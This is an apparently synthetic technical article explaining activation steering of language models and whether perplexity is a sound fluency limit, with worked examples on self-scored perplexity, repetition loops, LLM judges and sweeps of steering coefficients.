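# Fluency limits on activation steering, and whether perplexity detects harmful outputs

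## What activation steering, perplexity and an operating range are

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its trained weights unchanged. Usually the operator multiplies a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, by a steering coefficient, which sets the strength and sign of the change, and adds the result to the activations at a chosen point in the model. A suitable vector can make a chatbot flatter its users more or less, or refuse more of their requests, but too large a coefficient produces degenerate text (repetition, fragments or nonsense). Operators therefore need a rule for limiting the coefficient. A common choice is a fluency limit, which rejects every setting whose text scores worse than a stated threshold on some measure of fluency, often perplexity. The operating range is the set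 of coefficients allowed by whatever rule the operator has stated.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is" it might give "Paris" 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of alternatives. To generate text, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A page of output takes hundreds of these steps, and one strange token becomes part of the input for every step after it.

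A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to predict the next token. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) lists 32 layers and an internal vector of 4,096 numbers per token for Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta often used in steering research. The model first converts each token into such a vector. Each layer then computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens in the context, and a small feed-forward network works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model decodes the accumulated vector into next-token probabilities. Researchers call this running total the "residual stream" and its values at a given layer and token "activations". The usual reference for "residual stream" is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).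 Two founding papers of activation steering, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) and *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), cite it.

Since the layers work by addition, an operator with access to the activations can add something too, and the later layers will process the sum like any other input. Turner and colleagues point out that adding values to roughly chosen memory locations would break an ordinary program, so it is not obvious that a model should still produce sensible text. To explain why it can, they hypothesize that models store a feature such as "loving rather than hateful" as a direction in activation space, and that this direction stays about the same across many different inputs. If so, moving the activations along the direction strengthens the feature and leaves most other things unchanged.

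### Building a steering vector and adding it

To find such a direction, one compares activations on contrasting examples. The procedure that later work most often takes as its starting point is Contrastive Activation Addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which many papers cite as Rimsky et al. (2024), after its conference version. It starts from two-option questions. One of them asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; answer A consents and answer B does not. The experimenters make two copies of the question, one ending in each letter, run both through the model, and record the activations at the letter. They subtract the second set from the first and average the differences over the whole dataset, which typically holds hundreds of questions:

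v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Here h⁺ᵢ is the activation for the copy of question i that ends in the wanted behaviour, h⁻ᵢ is the activation for the other copy, and N is the number of questions. Both copies contain the same question, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels topic and wording. Activations are measured at the final token because, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains, attention has by then gathered information from all the preceding context. Activation Addition, the earlier method of Turner and colleagues, is faster but noisier because it takes the difference from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

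The intervention itself is one line:

x′ = x + αv

where x is the activation at the chosen layer, v the steering vector, α the steering coefficient and x′ the activation that the rest of the model receives. Panickssery and colleagues apply it at every token position after the user's prompt. To choose the layer they tried all of them with coefficients of 1 and −1. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one.

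Suppose an activation held two numbers instead of 4,096. If the positive examples average (3, 1) and the negative ones (1, 1), then v = (2, 0). A coefficient of 1.5 changes an activation of (0, 4) to (3, 4), and a coefficient of −1.5 changes it to (−3, 4). If the prompt has already elicited the behaviour and the activation starts at (3, 4), a coefficient of 1.5 changes it to (6, 4). *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of the method, because steering adds the same amount regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present, so the coefficient does not fully determine the result.

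A coefficient alone is also a poor measure of the size of the disturbance, because steering vectors differ in length between behaviours and the residual stream grows longer from layer to layer. Relative strength corrects for this by dividing the length of the added vector, αv, by the typical length of the activations at that layer. In the two-number example, if 4 is a typical length, a coefficient of 1.5 gives 3/4 = 0.75. Even relative strength does not predict when text will break down. Turner and colleagues found that an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked well in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, at a coefficient of 10, where the added vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. They roughly estimated that about 90% of the residual stream then came from the steering vector, and the model still wrote coherent, very angry English.

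### Weak, useful and excessive steering

Take an invented vector for enthusiasm and the request "Describe the hotel." The coefficients below are invented as well.

| Coefficient | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | The hotel is ten minutes from the station. The rooms are small but clean. |
| 0.5 (weak) | The hotel is ten minutes from the station. The rooms are small but very clean. |
| 3 (useful) | The hotel is a pleasant ten-minute walk from the station, and its small rooms are spotless. |
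| 12 (excessive) | Lovely the hotel so lovely lovely rooms and the so the lovely lovely |

Real breakdowns look much like the last row, though they are often less complete. When Turner and colleagues added a vector for talking about weddings at a coefficient of 100, GPT-2-XL's output stayed on topic but became ungrammatical. One sentence was "I don't know what i n the being of it." The hotel description becomes unusable somewhere between coefficients of 3 and 12, with no exact cutoff. Reading samples at every setting is slow and readers disagree, so a numerical measure is appealing.

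### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text token by token, and at each position one notes the probability it had given to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

with pᵢ the probability of token i given the tokens before it, and N now the number of tokens. For a text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386. Their mean is 1.040, and exp(1.040) is about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token probability 1 would reach the minimum, a perplexity of 1.

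If the third token's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.01, the mean negative logarithm rises to 2.018 and the perplexity to about 7.5. In a text of four hundred tokens, the same drop would raise the perplexity by only about 1%. Perplexity responds to broken text because such text usually has many improbable tokens.

Some papers report the average before taking the exponential and call it cross-entropy, which carries the same information as perplexity. The formula does not specify which text to score or which model supplies the probabilities, and the founding papers differed on both.

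### What the founding papers checked

Turner and colleagues measured perplexity on human-written sentences from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, which they sorted into those about weddings and those about other things. With a weddings vector at a coefficient of 1, GPT-2-XL's perplexity fell by about an eighth on the wedding sentences and by less than 1% on the rest. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the vector made the model better at predicting text about weddings without making it worse at predicting ordinary prose. They also tested general knowledge with ConceptNet, a set of sentences to complete, such as one about what a salad spinner removes, and found a negligible change. Both checks used the weddings vector, whereas most of the paper's striking demonstrations used other vectors at coefficients between 4 and 15. Raw coefficients of different vectors are not strictly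 comparable, but the checks provide little evidence about those settings. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine reasoning.

A 2024 revision of the paper added perplexity scores for generated text, calculated using probabilities from a separate OpenAI model. How much steering raised perplexity depended heavily on the task. Making LLaMA-3 less toxic raised the perplexity of its output from 6.3 to 6.7, while making OPT, an older open model, continue positive film reviews in a negative tone raised it from 8.95 to 24.2.

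To make a model's answers more truthful, Li and colleagues steered selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) instead of the residual stream. They shifted each head's activation in the direction from its average on false answers to its average on true ones. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. At the strength they chose, the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that the benchmark's method scored as both true and informative rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. Cross-entropy on OpenWebText also rose, from 2.16 to 2.48, equivalent to perplexity rising from about 8.7 to about 11.9. They reported a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.40, which measures how far the next-token probabilities had shifted from the unsteered model's. With stronger steering, the model answered more and more questions with "I have no comment", which is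 grammatical and never false but gives no information. Combined truthfulness and informativeness therefore rose with strength up to a point and then fell.

Panickssery and colleagues set their limit by quality ratings. They tried a wide range of coefficients on open-ended questions, then narrowed it because GPT-4 and human readers judged that the text deteriorated at the larger ones. To test the model's abilities, they used ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and reduced the options to two. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. With each of seven vectors at coefficients of 1 and −1, the average was between 0.57 and 0.65, and they concluded that steering had no significant effect. That conclusion is a little generous at the lower end. With two options, guessing would average 0.5, so the drop to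 0.57, which came from subtracting the hallucination vector, removes almost half of the model's margin over guessing. However, the sample of 570 questions is small, and some vectors raised the score. The MMLU test also did not cover the settings in the paper's opening example of steered conversation, which uses coefficients of 2 and −2 on the smaller model.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) surveyed what a dozen steering papers and benchmarks tested besides the intended effect. They credit Activation Addition and Inference-Time Intervention with a check on coherence, and Contrastive Activation Addition with a check on benchmark performance. Their table is somewhat coarse, since Turner and colleagues also tested Activation Addition on ConceptNet, and Li and colleagues tested Inference-Time Intervention on MMLU. Its main point still holds. By their count, none of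 the three founding papers tested whether steering disturbed behaviour closely related to its target, such as the refusal of harmful requests in a model steered to refuse fewer harmless ones.

### Two questions behind one limit

Suppose the hotel vector, at a coefficient of 6, gives: "The hotel is a short, delightful stroll from the station, and every spacious room looks out over the sea." The grammar is fine. The rooms are small, and there is no sea. Turner and colleagues produced a real case of this kind by subtracting activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Asked to continue a sentence about where people flock to see the tower, GPT-2-XL sent them to the Vatican and went on, fluently enough, about the dome of St Peter's. (The same vector failed to move Llama-13B, so the trick is not a dependable one.)

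Setting a limit on steering strength therefore requires checking whether the text is still well formed and whether its content is acceptable, meaning true where it makes a claim, competent where it performs a task, and harmless where the request was dangerous. The text alone is largely enough to judge whether it is well formed, and token probabilities are reasonable evidence for this. Judging the content requires outside information, such as the facts about the hotel, the right answer to the sum, or a standard for which requests a model should refuse. The perplexity formula includes none of this information. False or harmful text raises perplexity only when it is also improbable, and experiments are needed to determine whether that happens often enough to rely on.

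An operating range applies only as widely as the rule used to set it. Raj, who selected coefficients by how much they reduced benchmark accuracy, concludes that the usable range depends on the behaviour, the direction of steering, the layer, the model and the permitted loss of accuracy. He adds that passing his benchmarks does not guarantee safety in deployment. A range accepted on perplexity alone needs at least the same details. An operator can learn very little from "coefficients from −2 to 2" without knowing the vector, the layer, the model and the text on which perplexity was measured.

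## Choosing which text to score and which model scores it

The perplexity formula doesn't specify which text to score or which model scores it, and steering adds options for both. The text can be written by a person or generated by the steered model. The probabilities can come from the steered model, the same model without steering, or a different model. All of these combinations are called "perplexity", but they respond differently to the same damage, and one of them can improve even as the model gets much worse.

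### Three measurements and a ratio

Let p_α stand for the probabilities of the model steered with coefficient α, and q for those of a scoring model that the vector does not touch. Three measurements cover most of what an operator might do:

reference perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p_α(rᵢ) )

output perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln q(yᵢ) )

self-scored perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p_α(yᵢ) )

Here r is a fixed text chosen before the test, and y is text that the steered model generates. In output perplexity, q can be the unsteered version of the same model or an unrelated model.

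A raw value means little alone, because it depends on the text and the scorer as well as on the steering. Dividing by the value without steering gives the perplexity ratio:

R(α) = perplexity with steering / perplexity without steering

A perplexity ratio of 1 means no change. The rise that Li and colleagues measured on OpenWebText, from about 8.7 to about 11.9, is a ratio of about 1.4. For reference perplexity, the ratio compares two models' scores on the same text, while for output perplexity it compares one model's scores on two sets of texts. With self-scored perplexity, both the text and the scoring model change, so a ratio below 1 may mean that the text is better or that the model now assigns higher probability to worse text.

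### Reference perplexity

The usual reference text is a public collection such as WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles) or OpenWebText. The operator runs the text through the model with and without the vector and compares the perplexity. The test takes little compute and is repeatable because the model doesn't have to generate anything. A large rise in perplexity across varied text means that the vector has made the model worse at predicting language in general.

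How much steering raises perplexity depends on the text being scored. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steered Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, along a direction associated with French. They searched a random sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, for the passages whose scores changed most. A Dutch passage lost the most probability, and a French passage gained the most. The average change over such a collection therefore depends partly on how much Dutch and French it contains.

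Encyclopedia articles are also a poor match for a chatbot, whose job is answering questions. For chat models, Hao and colleagues therefore used the unsteered model's own answers as the fixed text and asked how probable the steered model found them. With Llama 3 8B at a coefficient of only 1, perplexity worsened on almost all topics, and they conclude that steering vectors harm performance even at small strengths. The measurement does not quite support that. If r is a sample from the unsteered model, whose probabilities are p₀, the logarithm of the ratio is

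ln R = (1/N) × Σ [ ln p₀(rᵢ) − ln p_α(rᵢ) ]

This test estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, as Hao and colleagues note, and that divergence is never negative. On average, any change in behaviour, including the one the operator wanted, pushes the ratio above 1. For example, a model that has successfully become more agreeable should assign lower probability to its old, blunter answers. The test measures how far the model has moved, and some of that movement may be harmless.

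Reference perplexity also misses errors that build up during generation. The model predicts each token from the preceding reference text, so its own mistakes never enter the context. A steered model might start repeating itself after fifty tokens of its own writing and still predict a Wikipedia article fairly well.

A fixed text also doesn't always suit the way the operator applies the vector. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) put English worked examples in the prompt, follow them with a question in another language, and add a vector that shifts activations towards that language. On a set of mathematics problems, steering only the tokens of the worked examples gave the best average accuracy. A fixed text such as a Wikipedia article contains no worked examples, so this method would have no tokens to steer.

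### Output perplexity

Output perplexity tests the text that users will see. The steered model answers a set of prompts, and an unsteered model scores the answers. Mistakes accumulate as they would in use, and broken grammar, stray fragments and sudden switches of language all raise perplexity because the scorer assigns them low probability.

If the scorer is the same model without steering, perplexity partly measures how far the text is from that model's default style. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) steered models with random vectors to leave a recognisable signature in their text. They regard perplexity here mainly as a measure of shift from the base model, and they used a separate classifier to judge quality. Using a different model as the scorer avoids tying the result to the tested model's original behaviour. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In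 LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) scored everything with OLMo2-13B, an open model outside their experiments, because they did not know in advance how each intervention would change a model's probabilities.

An outside scorer still assigns lower perplexity to text that resembles its own training data. Models also split text into tokens differently, so a perplexity of 8 from one scorer does not indicate the same predictability as an 8 from another. An operator who changes the scorer has to measure the unsteered baseline again.

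### Self-scored perplexity

In a simplified version of the enthusiastic hotel description, only three words can follow "The rooms are very". The unsteered model gives "clean" a probability of 0.5, "small" 0.3 and "lovely" 0.2. An excessive steering coefficient changes these to 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, so the model writes "lovely" nearly every time.

| Who wrote the word | Who scores it | Perplexity |
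|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | Unsteered model | 2.80 |
| Steered model | Unsteered model | 4.93 |
| Steered model | Steered model | 1.12 |

Output perplexity rises by a factor of 1.76, which is a clear warning, but self-scored perplexity falls to 40% of its former value and so appears to improve.

The general reason is a short piece of arithmetic. When the software samples text directly from the steered model's probabilities, the expected values are

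ln(self-scored perplexity) = H(p_α)

ln(output perplexity scored by the unsteered model) = H(p_α) + KL(p_α ‖ p₀)

where H is the entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its own next token, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the steered model from the unsteered one. Self-scoring leaves out the second term, so it contains no comparison with any standard outside the steered model. It catches the kind of breakdown in which the model becomes unsure and spreads its probability over thousands of tokens. It rewards the kind in which the model becomes certain of the wrong token.

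This mistake is also easy to make in code. If the operator means to measure output perplexity but leaves the routine that adds the vector active during scoring, the steered model will score its own text, and the results file will look normal.

### When very low perplexity means failure

Switching the vector off for scoring only partly solves the problem, because output perplexity contains the same entropy term. If steering concentrates the model's predictions enough, H can fall by more than KL rises, which lowers the perplexity. This usually happens when the output repeats itself. Language models are good at continuing patterns in their context, so once a phrase has appeared two or three times, almost any scoring model assigns a high probability to another repeat.

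Suppose the steered model repeats a strange five-token phrase. The scorer gives each token a probability of 0.02 on the first pass, 0.5 on the second and 0.95 on every later one. (The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.)

| Tokens scored | Times the phrase appears | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.3 |

At 100 tokens, the total negative log probability is 5 × 3.912 + 5 × 0.693 + 90 × 0.051, or about 27.6. The mean is 0.276, so the perplexity is exp(0.276), or about 1.3. If unsteered answers have a perplexity of 6, the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity is 0.22. This setting would pass a limit that rejects only high values, and would rank above a setting that left the model unharmed.

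Macocco and colleagues give the perplexity scores of five real examples. The scores are almost useless for ranking these examples by fluency. The lowest, 4.29, went to a loop of "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot". A plain, correct passage about carrots and beta-carotene scored 5.15, and the opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit scored 17.47. The highest, 50.31, went to "What is the sound of the carrot?", an odd but grammatical question.

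A simple check for loops is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. One steered model in the same study wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. The sentence has six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6. Written twice, it has six out of twenty, or 0.3, and each further repetition lowers the ratio. Ordinary prose also repeats more words as it gets longer, so ratios are comparable only between texts of similar length.

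A ratio below 1 does not prove that the text has collapsed. When Ardoin and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-1B on a question-answering task, its perplexity fell from 8.49 to 6.85, while their quality classifier's score only fell from 0.81 to 0.80. A low ratio is a reason to read the text, or at least to check its type-token ratio.

### Mean or median

A test produces one perplexity per answer, and the operator has to combine them. Take 100 answers of equal length, of which 97 have a perplexity of 5 and three are gibberish with a perplexity of 200. The mean is 10.9, the median is 5, and averaging the logarithms before taking the exponential gives 5.6. All three figures are correct summaries of the same answers. The median hides the gibberish completely, while the mean could lead a reader to think that the typical answer had got twice as bad. If the three bad answers are loops with a perplexity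 of 1.3 instead, the mean is 4.9 and none of the summaries shows anything. (Averaging over the tokens within one answer can hide a single false word in a similar way, a problem that belongs with the evidence on false statements.)

Averages across models have the same weakness. Ardoin and colleagues steered four models with the same coefficient and compared how they answered questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum. The quality score runs from 0 to 1.

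| Model | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, steered | Ratio | Quality score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 8.12 | 17.99 | 2.22 | 0.55, 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.92 | 7.26 | 1.05 | 0.65, 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.79 | 5.79 | 1.00 | 0.81, 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.49 | 6.85 | 0.81 | 0.81, 0.80 |

The reported average rise of 26.72% is not representative of any of the four models. Without Ministral, the average is a fall of about 5%, and the median over all four is a rise of about 2.5%.

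Ardoin and colleagues treat Ministral as an outlier and say that manual inspection found no disruption of meaning in its answers. They may be right, but Ministral also had the largest drop in quality score, and it lost about four percentage points on the MMLU knowledge test, while each Llama model lost less than one. They had chosen the steering coefficient in preliminary tests on Llama-3.1-8B, so it may have been too strong for Ministral, and the outlying result may be a useful sign of real damage.

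In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.2-3B to emphasise particular values, such as social justice or factual accuracy, in answers about climate. Vectors for different values overlap, so strengthening one tends to strengthen the others, and they tested a correction that removes the overlap. Compared with uncorrected steering, the correction raised median perplexity by 0.19 and left judged fluency essentially unchanged. This is reassuring about the typical answer, but a few collapsed answers in a hundred would barely move the median. The 0.19 also excludes any increase caused by steering itself, and it is hard to interpret without a baseline, since it is nearly 10% of a perplexity of 2 but only about 1% of a perplexity of 20.

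### Length, decoding and the prompt

Short answers tend to have higher perplexity because the first tokens of a text are hard to predict with so little context. Macocco and colleagues cite this and a richer vocabulary to explain why instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) scored higher in their tests. A vector that makes a model terse can therefore raise perplexity without damaging the output. Cutting every answer at the same length removes some of this effect but may hide loops that start later. Macocco and colleagues stopped at 100 tokens and found that using 300 made little difference to relative changes in their measures. Pan and colleagues allowed up to 256 tokens, and Ardoin and colleagues up to 512.

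Decoding is the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities before sampling, and greedy decoding, the limit as temperature approaches 0, always takes the most probable token. Greedy decoding gives repeatable results, and its text usually has low perplexity under the model that wrote it. When perplexity is low, a small absolute change is a large relative one, so perplexity ratios from greedy decoding are hard to compare with those from sampling at temperature 1. Pan and colleagues decoded greedily, as did Kirtane and Huang when they checked whether steering had pushed answers away from the model's own distribution.

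Kirtane and Huang select the layer, coefficient and token positions separately for each language, which further complicates their check because the ratios for two languages may describe interventions of quite different strength. When no setting beat the unsteered model on validation questions, as with Japanese on one mathematics benchmark, they leave the model unsteered. That language then adds a ratio of exactly 1 to any average that includes it, which makes steering look gentler than it is.

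Some decoding rules suppress the symptom being tested for, such as repetition. In their steering experiments, Ardoin and colleagues applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Macocco and colleagues set theirs to 1.0, which means no penalty, and saw a great deal of repetition. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the penalty may not explain the contrast. Even so, an operator who tests with a penalty and deploys without one has tested a different system from the one deployed.

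The first of two separate decisions about the prompt is whether to give it to the scoring model as context for the answer. Ardoin and colleagues tested whether perplexity could distinguish models' summaries of news articles from human ones. With the prompt included, Llama-3.1-8B assigned its own summary a lower perplexity than a human one in about 99% of random pairings. Without the prompt, the figure was 48%, which is about chance. For Ministral it dropped from almost 100% to 32%, meaning that the human summaries usually had the lower perplexity, possibly because they were in the model's training data. The prompt can therefore decide the result for short answers like these summaries, which were only a sentence or two long. Longer answers would supply more of their own context.

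The other decision is whether to count the prompt's own tokens in the average. Suppose a 300-token prompt has a mean negative log probability of 2, and steering raises the mean over a 100-token answer from 1 to 2. The perplexity of the answer alone rises from 2.7 to 7.4, a ratio of 2.7. Over all 400 tokens, it rises from 5.8 to 7.4, a ratio of 1.3, because the prompt is identical in both runs and dilutes the change. For output perplexity, it is sensible to include the prompt in the scorer's input but average over only the answer's tokens.

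### Judged fluency

The main alternative to perplexity is an LLM judge, which means having a language model rate a text's fluency using a written rubric. Macocco and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two. They tried to make four open models write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, golf or the colour blue. The models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and each was tested in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The study compared five methods: prompting, fine-tuning, Contrastive Activation Addition, Inference-Time Intervention, and Linear AcT, which applies a fitted linear map to the activations instead of adding a fixed vector. For each combination of model, method and concept, they generated 1,000 continuations of generic prompts such as "Describe a place." In a second task, they tried to make the models less toxic.

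The judge, an instruction-tuned OLMo2-32B, rated each text's fluency as 0 (incomprehensible or repetitive), 1, or 2 (almost perfect). It separately rated whether the concept was present and whether the text followed the prompt. When steering inserted a concept into a base model's output, fluency fell substantially, partly because the model repeated itself. The instruction-tuned models kept fluency scores near 2, but steering hardly inserted the concept, so their high scores are weak evidence that steering does little damage to such models. Because a vector that does nothing also leaves fluency intact, a fluency score needs to be read alongside a measure of the intended effect.

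Macocco and colleagues then averaged each measure for all 48 combinations of model and method, including the unmodified models, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0. Looping text had low perplexity but was judged to have low fluency, while fine-tuned models wrote ornate prose that had high perplexity and was judged to have high fluency. One example of this prose was "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". The type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency.

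The correlation of 0 comes from 48 averages that mix eight models and several unrelated methods, which is a good reason not to apply a perplexity value from one model or method to another. An operator looking for a limit compares one model and one vector at increasing coefficients, and there perplexity may follow fluency quite well until the output starts to loop. Macocco and colleagues suggest that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models and is less reliable for judging individual texts, which is hard to reconcile with a zero correlation between model-level averages. The evidence for the type-token ratio is also narrow, because repetition was the main failure in these experiments. The ratio would score words drawn at random from a dictionary almost perfectly, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would be sensitive enough for subtler methods.

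These results depend on the judge rating fluency accurately, so Macocco and colleagues compared its ratings with their own. They drew 1,200 texts at random from the concept experiments, divided them among themselves, and rated them using the judge's instructions, without knowing which method had produced each text. The table covers 1,188 of these texts.

| Difference between human and judge on fluency | Texts | Share |
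|---|---|---|
| None | 1,004 | 85% |
| One point | 169 | 14% |
| Two points | 15 | 1% |

The linear kappa was 0.620. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The linear version counts a two-point difference as twice as serious as a one-point difference. The study cites a convention that treats values above 0.60 as substantial agreement. The judge did better on whether the concept was present (0.779) and worse on whether the text followed the prompt (0.456). All the raters also scored 30 further texts, and their agreement with one another averaged 0.82 across the measures. The judge is therefore usable for scoring fluency, but it is probably less consistent than another person would be.

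The validation has limits that matter for setting a coefficient. The researchers rated the texts themselves, and the texts were short continuations about everyday concepts, with no steering of behaviours such as refusal. For fluency, they report the size of the disagreements but not their direction, so the judge could be systematically lenient. If unsteered answers already average close to 2, the top of the three-point scale, a slight awkwardness that would raise perplexity may not change the judge's score, which is a good reason to keep both measures.

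Even so, steering researchers don't always check their judges this much. Hao and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate steered answers for "coherency", and acknowledge that they did not verify its ratings against human ones. Their rubric also covered a different quality, because it asked about consistency of meaning as well as grammar. Macocco and colleagues told their judge to disregard relevance, informativeness and coherence with any wider context. Under Macocco and colleagues' rubric, the hotel description with the invented sea view deserves a 2.

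## Setting a limit from a sweep of steering strengths

To set a fluency limit, an operator runs a sweep, measuring fluency with one vector at a series of steering coefficients, and then applies a rule to the results. Researchers use several rules, which can allow quite different coefficients from the same data.

### The sweep, step by step

1. Fix the model, the layer, the vector, the token positions and the decoding settings. Changing any of them means running a new sweep.
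2. Choose a grid of coefficients that includes 0 and runs from settings with no visible effect to settings that clearly break the text.
3. Generate answers to the same prompts at every coefficient, and record both the intended effect and the fluency.
4. Apply the rule, which should be in writing before the results come in.
5. Run the chosen coefficient on new prompts that played no part in the choice.

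Logarithmic spacing suits an operator who does not know the useful scale in advance. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 and Mistral models towards concepts such as humour and truthfulness. They spaced 31 coefficients logarithmically, up to 128 in either direction for Llama 2 and 512 for Mistral. A coarse grid leaves the limit uncertain. If a coefficient of 10 passes and 20 fails, the operator should use 10 or test values in between.

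The sweep also shows the weakest coefficient that has an effect. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured this for directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into directions that each ideally stand for one concept. They steered Gemma-2-2B along 100 refusal-related directions at layer 20, using nine coefficients from 0 to 20, and recorded the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Twelve directions never produced that increase. Of the other 88, 23 needed a coefficient of 2, 39 needed 3, 25 needed 5 and one needed 10. They excluded layer 24 of the same model from their main analysis because the text collapsed at too many points on the grid.

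Recording only the effect is risky because a classifier can count nonsense as a success. For example, broken text is rarely toxic. The test prompts should also include ordinary requests, since a deployed vector acts on those too. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) tested three vectors for reducing toxicity on 100 harmless prompts. All three lowered the average toxicity score to 0.0006, but median perplexity rose from 27.5 without steering to 30.4 with one vector and to 41.8 and 46.0 with the others.

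Testing the chosen coefficient on new prompts matters because picking the best of several noisy results favours those that look good by chance. Saadatinia and colleagues apparently chose each method's best coefficient on the same held-out prompts they used to report its effect, 50 of which called for the behaviour they wanted to reduce. On Gemma-2-2B, the reduction in toxicity had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across prompts, so an average over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03. If six coefficients with no real effect had independent errors of that size, the best of them would appear to reduce toxicity by nearly 0.04 on average, whereas the smallest effect Saadatinia and colleagues accepted was 0.02. The real bias is smaller than 0.04 because all the coefficients share the same prompts.

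### Why a raw coefficient does not carry over

Relative strength measures how large the added vector is compared with the activations it joins:

relative strength = |α| × ‖v‖ / typical ‖x‖

The double bars mean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The typical length of x is the mean or median over tokens at the chosen layer when the unsteered model runs on ordinary prompts. If a steering vector has length 2 and the coefficient is 6, the added vector has length 12. At an early layer where activations have a typical length of 15, the relative strength is 0.8. At a later layer where their typical length is 60, it is 0.2, and the operator would need a coefficient of 24 to reach 0.8 again.

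Models differ in the same way. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) tested sliders that steer a chatbot towards, for example, cheaper or more luxurious suggestions. With the same kind of vector applied to 24 layers of each model, Mistral-7B tolerated coefficients from about −30 to 30, while Qwen2.5-7B tolerated only about −10 to 10. Von Rütte and colleagues found a wider spread. For the best setting for each of six concepts, they list the largest coefficient that kept perplexity below 10, which was 4 for creativity in Llama 2 and 128 for compliance in Mistral. Those settings also differ in how the vector was fitted and how many layers it acted on, so the model alone does not explain the gap.

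Some researchers scale every vector to length 1 before the sweep. The coefficient then equals the length of the added vector, but this does not correct for the length of the activations. Von Rütte and colleagues instead rescale each activation to its original length after adding the vector, so the coefficient affects only the activation's direction. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, adding it turns the activation by 45 degrees. If it is ten times as long, it turns the activation by 84 degrees. Without rescaling, the same coefficients would also lengthen the activation.

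The number of steered layers also affects perplexity. When Saadatinia and colleagues applied Contrastive Activation Addition to Gemma-2-2B at a coefficient of −3, the perplexity ratio was 1.31 with one steered layer and 6.37 with four. Relative strength is therefore useful for choosing the first grid and reporting what was tested, but it cannot replace the sweep, since GPT-2-XL stayed coherent at a relative strength of nearly 10.

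### A perplexity window

A perplexity window accepts a coefficient if the perplexity ratio lies between two bounds. The upper bound is meant to exclude incoherent text, and the lower bound is meant to exclude loops. The rule is easy to state and reproduce, and using a ratio accounts for models' different baseline perplexities.

Saadatinia and colleagues set bounds of 0.01 and 1.5 on the perplexity ratio, which they call normalised perplexity. Their method steers several layers at once along sparse-autoencoder directions that are similar from layer to layer, and they compared it with eight others at reducing toxicity, anger and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed). To choose the bounds, they had an LLM judge score the fluency of outputs with many different ratios, then read the same outputs themselves, all on data separate from the main test. They do not name the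 model that supplied the probabilities, which makes the bounds hard to transfer, because whether a repetitive loop scores well or badly can depend on that model.

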